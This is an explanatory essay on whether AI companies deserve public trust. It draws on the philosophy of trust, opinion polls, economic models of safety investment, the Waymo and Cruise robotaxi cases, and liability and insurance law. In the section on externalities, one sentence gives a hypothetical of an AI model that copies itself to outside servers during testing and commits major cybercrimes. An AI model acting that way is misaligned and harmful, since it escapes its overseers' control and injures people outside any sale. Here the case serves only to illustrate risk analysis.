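# Whether large technology companies can be trusted with powerful AI

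## What it means to trust a company with powerful AI

Powerful AI is AI that can do most expert intellectual work, or that can cause or prevent harm on a national scale. A few companies are trying to build it, and people disagree about whether they will do so safely and for the public good. Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how technology companies have behaved and how well governments regulate. Some of it is about the word "trust", which people use to mean several different things.

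### Who builds frontier AI, and what they decide

As of December 2026, the most capable publicly available models come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), which are some months behind. An organisation that trains the most capable models of its time is called a frontier developer, and nearly all frontier developers are businesses. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey of the field, counted 95 notable models in 2025, of which industry produced 87 (91.6%). Universities working alone produced one. OpenAI released 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic 7.

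The 91.6% applies only to models that the research group Epoch AI picked by hand as "notable", for reasons such as a technical advance or heavy citation. The count also doesn't show who is ahead, since Anthropic released fewer notable models than Alibaba but is at the frontier.

These companies decide how large a model to train, on what data and for which abilities. They decide which dangers to test for before release and how thoroughly to test. They also choose when to release the model and whether to offer it to the whole public, a few selected partners or nobody outside the company. Governments have begun to press companies on some of these choices, but the developer still makes each of them first and usually knows far more than anyone who might object. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of 95 models without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose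 the model size, amount of training data or length of training for several of their largest models. An outsider who wants to check a safety claim therefore often has to start from the company's own account.

### Trust and reliance

People seldom trust anyone with everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the usual form of the relation as "A trusts B to do X", which comes from the political scientist Russell Hardin. Specifying who trusts whom to do what can prevent many disagreements. A programmer may trust a developer to keep her code private, while a father doubts that the same developer will keep its chatbot from harming his son. These two views do not contradict each other. Someone who has never used the product, and never chose to trust the developer, may still have to depend on it to stop a model from helping a stranger build a weapon.

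The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), described trust as a relation with three parts: A trusts B with some valued thing C. She reasoned that people can't look after everything they care about by themselves, and that anyone close enough to a thing to take care of it is also close enough to damage it. Trusting someone therefore means giving them discretion, within limits. Her example of someone who exceeds those limits is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and paints it. He means well, but he has acted in an untrustworthy way because nobody had left that decision to him. A developer that people trust with their email would likewise exceed its limits if it set about reorganising their economy, however good its intentions.

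Baier also separated trust from reliance. Suppose someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop. Customers may have no choice but to keep buying there, and they can rely on the shopkeeper to take precautions because he wants to protect his profits. They trust him only if they also count on his good will, that is, on his not wanting them to come to harm. Only people who trust someone can be betrayed. Kant's neighbours, for example, relied on his regular habits as a clock, and they would have been disappointed but not betrayed if he had slept in one morning.

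Someone who argues that an AI developer will be careful because an accident would ruin its business is appealing to the company's self-interest. On Baier's account, that is a reason to rely on the company but not to trust it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hardin held that people are trustworthy when their own interest in maintaining a relationship leads them to take the other person's interests into account. Companies make roughly this case to their customers. The encyclopedia's counterexample is an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he likes to have them around to daydream about. He is reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his reason. Hardin's idea is also hard to apply to AI because it requires a relationship that the trusted party wants to keep, and a bystander who buys nothing from the developer has none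 to offer.

Baier's account of trust as reliance on good will also has problems. People trust strangers without assuming any particular good will, and a con artist counts on his victim's good will without trusting her. It is also a little strange to speak of a corporation's good will. For a citizen judging an AI company, it probably matters more whether the motive she is counting on will last when caution becomes expensive than whether her attitude counts as trust or reliance.

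### Trustworthiness

A company can be trustworthy without anyone noticing, because trustworthiness is a property of the company, while trust is an attitude other people have toward it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long complained that public debate focuses on trust and neglects trustworthiness. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk at the Houses of Parliament, she said, "Trust is the response. Trustworthiness is what we have to judge." *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017), a briefing note for the British Academy, calls it foolish to aim simply for more trust in institutions. The sensible aim is to trust those who deserve it and mistrust those who do not. More trust would not have helped Bernard Madoff's clients, who trusted him with billions of dollars for almost two decades while he was stealing from them.

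*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) lists three factors that make B trustworthy, and much later research on organisations builds on it. Ability is B's competence in the domain in question. Benevolence is how far A believes that B wants to do A good. Integrity means that B keeps to principles A finds acceptable. In plainer words, the three factors are competence, motives and honesty.

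The plainer words change the meaning slightly. "Motives" is broader than benevolence because it also covers a company that is careful out of fear or greed. "Honesty" is narrower than integrity. A developer that announced it puts growth ahead of caution, and then did so, would be honest, but anyone who rejected that principle would still say it lacked integrity as Mayer and colleagues define it. Honesty should still be considered separately for AI developers, because outsiders learn about a developer's competence and motives largely from what it chooses to disclose.

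### Trusting a person and trusting an institution

In *AI and Trust* (2023), a talk at Harvard, the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguished interpersonal trust from social trust. Interpersonal trust is the kind people have in a friend, because they know her intentions and expect her to act on them. It rests on morals and reputation. Social trust is confidence in how strangers will behave. It rests on laws and security technologies, such as the tracking and ratings that let an Uber driver and a passenger share a car without fear. People can rely on interpersonal trust when a friend carries a parcel across town, but a worldwide delivery service needs social trust.

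Schneier complains that people confuse interpersonal trust with social trust, especially when dealing with corporations, which he describes as exactly as immoral as the law and their reputations allow. Companies profit from this confusion, and he expects chatbots to deepen it, because users are likely to treat a product that talks like a person as a friend and forget the company behind it. He concludes that governments have to create social trust by regulating the organisations that build and control AI. He repeated the argument two years later in a column also called *AI and Trust* (2025).

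Schneier's social trust, which he says amounts to no more than reliability and predictability, is very nearly what Baier calls reliance. So two people can agree that "we can't trust AI companies" and mean different things. A follower of Baier means that the companies don't care about us, which no law will change, while a follower of Schneier means that the law does not yet make them behave reliably, which new legislation might fix.

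O'Neill and Bardrick argue that institutions stay honest and competent only if a good internal culture supports them, and that too much regulation creates a culture of doing only what the rules require. If they are right, one company can deserve much more trust than another under the same law. Schneier's description of corporations mostly doesn't account for this difference.

### The passenger and the kind founder

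A passenger boards a plane run by a carrier she had never heard of until she bought the ticket. She has not met the pilot and does not know what sort of people own the company. By Baier's test, she is mostly relying on licences, inspections and the pilot's own wish to get home, rather than trusting. Schneier uses nearly the same example, and says that he trusted the airline that puts trained and rested pilots in its cockpits more than he trusted any particular pilot. The passenger's confidence is reasonable because other people have checked the competence she cannot judge and will punish the carrier if it cheats.

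She still trusts the airline to some extent, though. If it skipped repairs and forged its maintenance log, she could fairly say that it had betrayed her, which suggests that she was counting on its honesty all along. Inspectors work partly from records that the airline gives them, so the law reduces the need for honesty but does not remove it.

Whether people could trust AI developers in the way passengers trust airlines is a question of fact. Aviation regulators have learned what to inspect from decades of accident investigations. Frontier developers and the officials who oversee them have only imperfect methods for finding out what a new model will do, so anyone who trusts a developer in that way is relying on much weaker checks.

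A founder may be kind, truthful and sincerely worried about the dangers of her product, while her company lacks the competence to build it safely. It would be a mistake to trust her to build a safe system, though one might well trust her to refund a customer or to own up after an accident. Her honesty is of limited help. If her engineers cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one, she will say in good faith that the model is safe, and even a listener who could detect every lie would not learn whether it is.

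The founder is also not the company, since investors can replace her and employees she has hardly met make many of the decisions. Schneier warns that people mistake an organisation for its spokesperson, and a likeable founder makes that mistake easier. Her admirers do badly despite knowing a great deal about her motives, whereas the passenger does well without knowing anyone's. A defence of an AI company, or an attack on one, is therefore incomplete if it rests on the character of the people who run it.

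### What the polls measure

Few Americans trust the people in charge of AI companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 24% of adults had some or a lot of trust in those leaders, while 74% had little or none, including 45% who chose "none at all". Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026), published on 4 December, gives the newest figure, which covers technology leaders in general. It reports that 33% had confidence in them to act in the public's best interests, lower than for the other groups in the survey. *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026) reports that only 4% had a great deal of confidence.

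Americans trust the government to regulate AI no more than they trust companies to develop it responsibly. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 67% had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively, and 59% doubted that US companies would develop it responsibly (The Next Web, 2026). In an October AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

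Most Americans want more regulation of AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling project, found that 66% supported more regulation. So did 62% of frequent AI users, which suggests that many people use AI without trusting its makers to govern themselves. People also seem to doubt the available regulators. When Navigator asked them to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies, while 17% trusted none of the bodies listed.

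These figures measure trust rather than trustworthiness, for reasons O'Neill gives in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture at Gresham College. Pollsters ask about a whole class of people, but a sensible judgement distinguishes between its members. Someone can distrust bankers and still have good grounds for trusting her own. People's attitudes also don't always match the evidence. Parents who refused the measles vaccine mistrusted something that deserved trust, while Madoff's clients trusted someone who didn't deserve it. Trustworthiness is much harder to survey, partly because untrustworthy people have to hide the fact that they are untrustworthy.

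Polls of public confidence are useful to a legislator counting votes, but they don't show whether a particular developer tests its models properly. Between 2024 and 2026, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) shows that over the same period, the share of Democrats who lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. The same government cannot have become both better and worse at the same job, so unless the two groups had different jobs in mind, at least one was responding to something other than the government's competence.

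### Three positions

People hold roughly three positions on whether the companies deserve trust. One is that a company's own incentives lead it to act well, because an unsafe product drives away customers and brings lawsuits. People who hold this view conclude that governments can largely let developers set their own rules.

Others hold that only public regulation can make companies act well, because some of the harm would fall on people who neither buy nor sell the product. They want binding rules with penalties, and they accept some risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

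A third group would trust no developer with powerful AI, whether corporate or state-run. Its members would rather limit or halt the work than look for the right organisation to do it.

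## The argument that profit gives companies a reason to be safe

People who would let AI developers largely set their own rules usually argue that carelessness is bad for business, rather than that the developers are kind. This argument has one advantage over an appeal to a founder's good will: it still applies after the founder leaves, because her successor will also want to make money.

### The argument in premises

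The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An unsafe product costs the company that makes it customers, staff, reputation and legal damages.
2. The company can foresee these costs.
3. The costs outweigh what the company would gain by cutting corners.
4. So a company that seeks profit will invest in safety, and the amount will come close to what the public needs.

Suppose a company could save $10 million by skipping a round of tests, but skipping them would add a 1% chance of an accident that costs it $2 billion in lost sales and lawsuits. The expected loss is $20 million, so the company should run the tests even if nobody there cares about the victims.

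Changing these numbers can reverse the answer. If most of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, the accident might cost the company only $500 million. The expected loss is then $5 million, and skipping the tests is more profitable. Skipping them also looks more profitable if the company wrongly estimates the chance of an accident at 0.3%, or if it expects to hide its part in three accidents out of four.

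Even if all three premises are true, they show only that a company will spend on safety until another dollar would bring it less than a dollar in return. That amount is close to what the public needs only if the company's losses from an accident are about as large as everyone's combined losses.

### Smith and Friedman

Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that self-interest can serve the public. A merchant who invests at home for his own security, and where he expects the best return, also increases the nation's income without intending to, as if led by an invisible hand. But Smith thought some dangers required laws. He wanted to ban banks from issuing very small notes, and he compared the ban to rules requiring builders to put up party walls to stop fire from spreading.

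In his 1970 *New York Times Magazine* essay, *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*, Milton Friedman argued that companies should make as much money as possible while obeying the law and ethical custom, and without deception or fraud. The essay is often cited for the view that companies should pursue profit and nothing else, which omits these limits. Friedman also argued that an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interest justifies is spending other people's money.

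So Friedman supports only part of the argument. He would expect a company to be as safe as profit or the law requires, and he left any further safety to government. He also assumed that companies tell the truth, which matters in the Cruise case below.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks market pressure can spread good practice from one company to its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top" and explains how it works in hiring. When a candidate with several offers picks Anthropic because of a responsible practice it is known for, Amodei asks her to tell the companies she turned down that this was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals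 can also copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Amodei compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it happens without anyone directing it.

Companies' need for engineers strengthens the argument from profit in one respect. Bystanders who buy nothing from a developer can't punish it, but engineers who worry about bystanders can refuse to work there. If good engineers are scarce, these refusals hurt a careless company. However, this depends on what recruits can see from outside. They can easily find a published policy but can't easily tell how thorough a company's testing is, so a rival might win recruits back by matching the policy and skimping on the tests.

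Amodei's evidence is his own hiring experience, and he has an obvious stake in the conclusion. He also reports only that rivals became interested in X, not that they adopted it and kept to it when it became expensive.

Amodei acknowledges that a company at the front of the field speeds up everyone's progress in AI. It can also push its rivals harder to improve, though a company that is behind still has some influence. Someone who thinks AI is already moving too fast could accept everything Amodei says about recruits and still conclude that Anthropic does more harm than good. Amodei replies that Anthropic's record supports the strategy on the whole, though he concedes that the company has made many mistakes.

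He also writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. If so, this counts against the simple argument from profit, because a company that looked only at its returns would presumably not have done it. These sacrifices may have proved profitable later by helping recruitment and reputation, but Amodei doesn't base his argument on that. He is the best-known advocate of the race to the top, but he evidently doesn't think it is enough. He calls the race to the bottom "very real", and the same essay proposes legislation that would require developers to assess risks, undergo audits and admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors with employee-like access).

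### A model of who pays for safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out mathematically how much safety a market would produce when one provider trains a language model and several competing firms build it into their products. In his example, the firms are travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or is fined, while the provider bears no direct loss.

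The companies move in a fixed order, and each tries to maximise its own profit:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on making the model safe.
2. Each client firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each client decides how much further safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The clients compete by choosing how much to produce, and the market sets the prices.

Tsoy solves the game backwards, because a provider that is deciding what to spend will think ahead to the bargaining and the competition. Each client's cost of producing one unit is

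c = a + b/n^β

Here a is what a unit would cost with a perfectly trained model, including any accidents that no amount of training would prevent. The term b/n^β is the extra cost of imperfect training, where b is that cost when there is almost no safety data, n is the effective amount of safety data, and β is how quickly more data reduces accidents. If β is 0.5, quadrupling the data halves the extra cost, and halving it again takes sixteen times the original data. The quantity n combines the client's own data with the provider's. Tsoy gives the provider's data less weight because general-purpose training fits a travel agency less well than examples from its own customers.

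A client adds data until one more example costs as much as it saves. If λ is the price of an example and A is how much the client's profit depends on its cost per unit, it stops at

n = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Safety investment therefore rises with the penalty for accidents and falls with the price of data. Competition affects this investment through A. A client with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from its rivals. The client counts those sales as a gain, but for the industry they are only a transfer between firms. Competing clients therefore buy more safety than they would if they agreed to maximise their joint profit.

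For example, if five clients sell products that are halfway between unrelated and identical, and β is 0.5, Tsoy's formulas imply that each client trains on about 76% more safety data than would maximise the industry's joint profit.

This supports the argument from profit, but joint profit is a weak standard. Tsoy also calculates the amount that would be best for customers and companies together. The same five clients fall slightly short of it, while eight or more would exceed it. Even this second benchmark leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, which he adds only in an appendix. More competition also doesn't always mean more safety. Each additional rival reduces the profits that a client uses to pay for safety work, so safety can fall as firms enter the market, at least while there are few of them.

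The provider's incentive to invest in safety is weaker. Accidents cost it nothing directly, but it has some reason to invest because clients will pay more for a safer model that saves them money. However, it negotiates its fees after it has spent the money on safety, and it gets only part of the benefit. Suppose that better training would save ten clients $1 million each, and that the provider can capture half of any gain through its subscription fees. It will refuse to do the training if the cost is above $5 million, even though the training would be worth $10 million to the clients. Together, the clients would be willing to pay the difference, but each negotiates separately.

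Tsoy says only that the provider *may* invest too little. Competing clients partly want the provider to give them an advantage over each other, and this pushes it toward investing too much.

Frontier developers are the providers in this model, and the travel agencies are their clients. So the finding that competition encourages safety applies mainly to companies that use AI, and the possible shortfall applies to the companies that train it. Making the provider legally liable would not necessarily help. Tsoy finds that if a law only moved existing liability from clients to the provider, the provider would raise its fees and nobody's safety spending would change. New liability would usually increase safety spending, unless safety work could do little to reduce the accidents.

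Tsoy's model covers only lower-impact errors, such as toxic or unqualified answers, not catastrophes. This limit matters a lot for powerful AI. In the formula, accidents grow in proportion to use and shrink smoothly with more data, so a company can learn from many small failures what the next improvement is worth. It cannot learn the cost of a catastrophe this way, and it cannot lose more than it owns. Tsoy also assumes that AI doesn't allow one client to drive the others out of business, which may not hold for long. The model is purely theoretical, so it shows what profit-seeking companies would do under these assumptions, not what any company has done.

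The penalty b in the formula includes customers' anger and regulators' fines. A company might respond to both in the same way, but only the penalty from customers supports the claim that companies can be left to regulate themselves.

### Driverless cars as a test

If safety is profitable anywhere in AI, it should be with robotaxis. Companies run these AI systems among the public, and a crash is hard to miss because it has a time, a place and often a video. The company can therefore foresee the costs far better than a frontier developer can foresee the misuse of a new model. It also usually owns the car and has no driver to blame.

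Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has a very good safety record on city streets. Over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. The human figure includes an estimate of crashes that nobody reported to the police.

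Independent researchers found something similar with less data. From the crash reports companies filed between 2021 and 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, kept only those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported. According to its paper *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The advantage in San Francisco was only 35%.

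The institute could do this only for Waymo, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and no other company publishes its driverless miles. This is roughly what one would expect if profit drives disclosure, since a company with good numbers gains by publishing them and the others can withhold theirs.

Waymo's record fits the first premise well, since a company that wants people to ride in driverless cars has to make the cars safe. The record is weaker evidence that the market alone made them safe, because Waymo has also needed permits from California throughout. Crash data cannot show how much of the company's caution came from fear of losing riders and how much from fear of losing a permit.

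### Waymo on the freeways

Waymo's problems on freeways show more clearly who imposes the costs. Its published comparison is of little use for assessing these problems because the human benchmark excludes freeways. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after some of its cars had driven into construction zones. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars, and in July it resumed freeway rides, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

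The repair did not work well enough. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said the construction zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

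The May pause is the best example here of a company holding back without an order, but it may not have been entirely voluntary. The DMV told reporters that the November incidents came despite an earlier restriction as well as Waymo's repairs, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Either way, Waymo judged in July that its cars were ready, and it was wrong. In November the DMV, a public authority, blocked the cars from freeways, and Waymo now has to satisfy the DMV before they can return.

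Waymo does lose business because of the ban. Engadget points out that without freeways, trips may take longer and compare less well on price with Uber or Lyft. But the riders would be reacting to slower trips caused by the state's order. The danger was largely to construction workers, who were not there as customers and so could not respond by taking their business elsewhere.

Waymo's other recalls are also mixed evidence for this argument. In December 2025 it recalled about 3,000 cars because some had passed school buses that were letting children on or off. The recall was officially voluntary, but Michigan Public (2025) reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, had already opened an investigation in October in response to a news story about one such car.

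Waymo seems to have responded faster to the problem of flooded roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), dated 6 May, describes cars that might slow down but not stop for deep water on higher-speed roads. By then every affected car had a temporary fix that kept it away from some bad weather, as NHTSA noted in its acknowledgement of the recall, but Waymo was still working on a permanent one. A company that owns its whole fleet can update all the cars at once and bears the loss when water damages one, so Waymo's interests here were close to those of its passengers.

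The number of crashes can also grow while the crash rate falls. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company put more cars on the road, while crashes per million miles fell. If the cars replace worse human drivers, the city is still safer. But residents who see more Waymo accidents may not think so, and Waymo's reputation depends partly on what they see.

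### What Cruise left out

Cruise was General Motors' robotaxi company and a rival of Waymo in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped briefly, but its software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, so the car pulled forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 miles per hour.

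Cruise (2024) later filed two investigations of the crash with a California regulator. The engineering firm Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too, but that an attentive one would not have driven on without checking. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise told officials and found that more than 100 employees knew by the morning after the crash that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise staff briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV that day without mentioning the dragging. They planned to play a video that showed it and let the officials ask questions, but in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing that part properly.

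Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA and did not correct the omission in a second report ten days after the crash. Quinn Emanuel, working for Cruise and GM, found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead officials in the briefings. But later in 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

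According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting early news reports that their car had caused the accident. They told reporters and officials about the human driver but omitted what their own car did next. They cared about the company's reputation, as the first premise predicts, and this was part of why they said too little. Because a company loses reputation over the failures people hear about, it can avoid the loss by preventing failures or by keeping quiet about them, which costs less until someone finds out.

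NHTSA spotted the omission in a video it had requested from Cruise, and the DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. But customers could hardly have punished Cruise for something it had not told the press.

### Who closed Cruise

On 24 October, three weeks after the crash, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. It did so because, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the vehicles were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped its cars across the country. GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off almost a quarter of its nearly 4,000 employees, according to Fortune (2024).

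Losing its permits hurt Cruise more than the fines did. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, and the criminal case added $500,000. GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). A manager who weighed only the fines against a faster launch would therefore have had little reason to be candid.

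In December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis because of the time and money needed to expand and the increasingly competitive market. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year. The announcement didn't mention the crash, but the loss of its permits had forced Cruise off the road while its competitors kept driving. The closure therefore can't be attributed to regulators or the market alone.

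A defender of the argument from profit can still point out that Waymo, the company with the impressive safety record, is the one that survived. This is probably the best evidence the industry offers for the argument. But nobody can say how much safer Waymo was than Cruise, because Cruise's mileage was not public and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could not calculate its crash rate. Cruise also had much the same incentives as Waymo, since the two companies worked in the same city, wanted the same customers and answered to the same regulators. Cruise still chose to say nothing about the dragging on the morning after the crash, even though those incentives made that a terrible decision in hindsight.

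## Where private profit and the public good come apart

Cruise misjudged its own interests, but a company can also endanger the public even when it judges its interests correctly. This can happen when other people bear the harm, when the harm would cost more than the company owns, or when a rival would win the market if the company slowed down.

### Harm to people outside the sale

When a product harms people who neither sell nor buy it, its price does not reflect that harm, which economists call an externality. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. A brake failure could hurt the driver, who chose the car, but also a pedestrian who had no say in the purchase. If pedestrians would suffer most of the harm, a carmaker might profit by skipping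 tests whose benefit to the public would clearly exceed their cost.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, illustrates this problem with an AI system that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The customer gets what he wanted, while the harm falls on someone outside the sale. According to the report, companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace to its source. Victims can sue, as families have sued social media companies, but there are usually several businesses between a developer and the person its model hurts, and outsiders can't see most of what the developer did about the risk.

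This is an economic argument, and there is little direct evidence on how much AI companies underinvest in safety. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), acknowledged that nobody had directly studied safety investment in the AI market. It relied on theory and on other industries, such as early commercial aviation, where airlines with low profit margins sometimes skimped on safety.

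Defenders of the profit argument can reply that much safety work protects both customers and bystanders. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, largely agrees for small, frequent accidents. A chatbot that invents facts puts off paying customers, so developers have good reason to fix it. But preventing rare catastrophes gives a company no clear advantage over its competitors. Trout gives the example of a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. The model has no customers yet, so none can leave in response.

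A company might still protect outsiders for the sake of its reputation, or because its staff care about them. Askell and colleagues think most people in the industry do care, and warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can help make that true. But concern for reputation protects people least from the harms that Bengio and colleagues worry about most, since people can't blame a company for harm they can't trace to it. Microsoft, which sells facial recognition, asked for a law requiring safeguards against misuse of the technology. Askell and colleagues explain that without such a law, the safeguards might cost a company more than they brought in.

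### A firm cannot lose more than it owns

The law usually responds to external harm by making whoever caused it pay. A company that expected to pay for all the harm it did would count a stranger's injury as a cost of its own. But a company can't pay more than it has. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell described this as the "judgment proof problem", in which someone who can't pay in full has no reason to worry about the part of the bill beyond their means. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies this to startups that sell AI legal advice, which often have little money and write terms of service that limit what they owe.

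For example, suppose a developer could delay a model at a cost of $200 million, and the delay would cut the chance of a $100 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The delay reduces expected harm by $500 million, so it is worthwhile for society. But a firm that can lose at most $20 billion reduces its own expected loss by only $100 million. It does better by releasing the model now, even if it is certain to be held liable for any accident.

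The delay would be worth its cost to the firm only if the firm stood to lose more than $40 billion. Even a firm that could pay the full $100 billion would release the model now if it thought its victims had less than a 40% chance of winning in court.

One objection is that a company's current assets understate what it has to lose. Trout discusses work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who point out that the owners of a bankrupt firm also lose its future profits. If the firm in the example expected large future profits, it might have $60 billion at stake instead of $20 billion, and would choose to delay. However, Evans and Gilpatric found that a firm more likely to go bankrupt from poor sales than from an accident takes even less care than its limited assets would suggest. A start-up burning through its investors' money could easily be in this position.

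Trout also asked which AI companies could pay $20 billion, which is about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while many start-ups probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money from investors. Trout used financial data from 2024 and 2025, so the conclusions about the start-ups may no longer hold.

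No company could pay for the damage AI could do in the worst cases. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts. One anonymous participant wrote that developers stand to gain trillions of dollars from AI that might cause human extinction, and that nobody would hold them liable if it did. This is one expert's opinion, but the point about liability is hard to dispute.

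### Strict liability and punitive damages

Under ordinary negligence law, a company pays for harm only if it took less than reasonable care. Trout notes that in practice courts mostly compare the company with the best practice in its industry. If the whole industry is careless, a careless company may owe nothing. Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, so victims must prove that its product caused the harm but not what its engineers should have done. But it doesn't change the incentives of the firm in the example, which already expected to lose in court.

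Courts could deter that firm by awarding punitive damages, which are added to victims' compensation as punishment, for smaller accidents. Suppose the same carelessness causes ten small accidents for every catastrophe. The firm can't pay $80 billion of the catastrophe's cost, so a court could add a tenth of that, $8 billion, to the damages for each small accident. Delay would halve the chance of a small accident from 10% to 5%, saving the firm $400 million in expected punishment on top of the $100 million it already counted. Its total saving would then match society's gain of $500 million.

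But a court would have to know the ratio of small accidents to catastrophes, which nobody knows for a catastrophe that has never happened. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court also indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. An $8 billion punishment would therefore usually require victims to have lost more than $800 million.

Broad liability can also drive useful products off the market. Ball (2025) writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that by the 1980s American liability law had caused a panic among insurers. Vaccine makers, day-care providers and town governments found insurance unaffordable, and some could not buy it at all. This objection is strong for vaccines, which also protect people who never took them, but weaker for a product that does outsiders more harm than good. Ball adds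 that most injury cases end in dismissal or settlement, so courts seldom establish what happened or set a precedent.

### When compulsory insurance works

Insurance makes a company pay for a possible accident in advance, through its premiums. Suppose the law required the firm in the example to buy $20 billion of cover on top of its own $20 billion. If the insurer priced the risk accurately, the delay would lower the premium by $100 million. Together with the $100 million the firm already saved, this would exactly equal the cost of the delay. So even with roughly the largest cover on the market, the firm would only break even by delaying.

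The law would have to require firms to buy insurance, because a firm gains nothing by insuring against losses it would never have to pay. Insurance also creates moral hazard, since people take less care when someone else bears the loss. It therefore reduces harm only if the insurer's pricing and inspections prevent more harm than the moral hazard causes. Trout finds that studies of pollution show firms with limited assets taking less care, and that compulsory insurance can help.

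According to Trout, insurers do best when they cover a few large customers for large losses, can see how careful each customer is, and work under clear and strict liability. American Nuclear Insurers comes close to this. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and bases its premiums partly on what the inspectors find. Where liability is less clear, an insurer may find it cheaper to reduce lawsuits than accidents. Trout cites research finding that cyber insurers hired lawyers who buried damning information about their customers.

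Trout proposes requiring only the developers of the most capable models to buy insurance against named catastrophes, with a limit of at least about $2 billion per policy. A developer could not use a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because it would then be insuring itself. A broader requirement with limits of about $100 million would achieve little, since insurers would make only a modest effort to assess the risks and would wait to learn the rest from claims.

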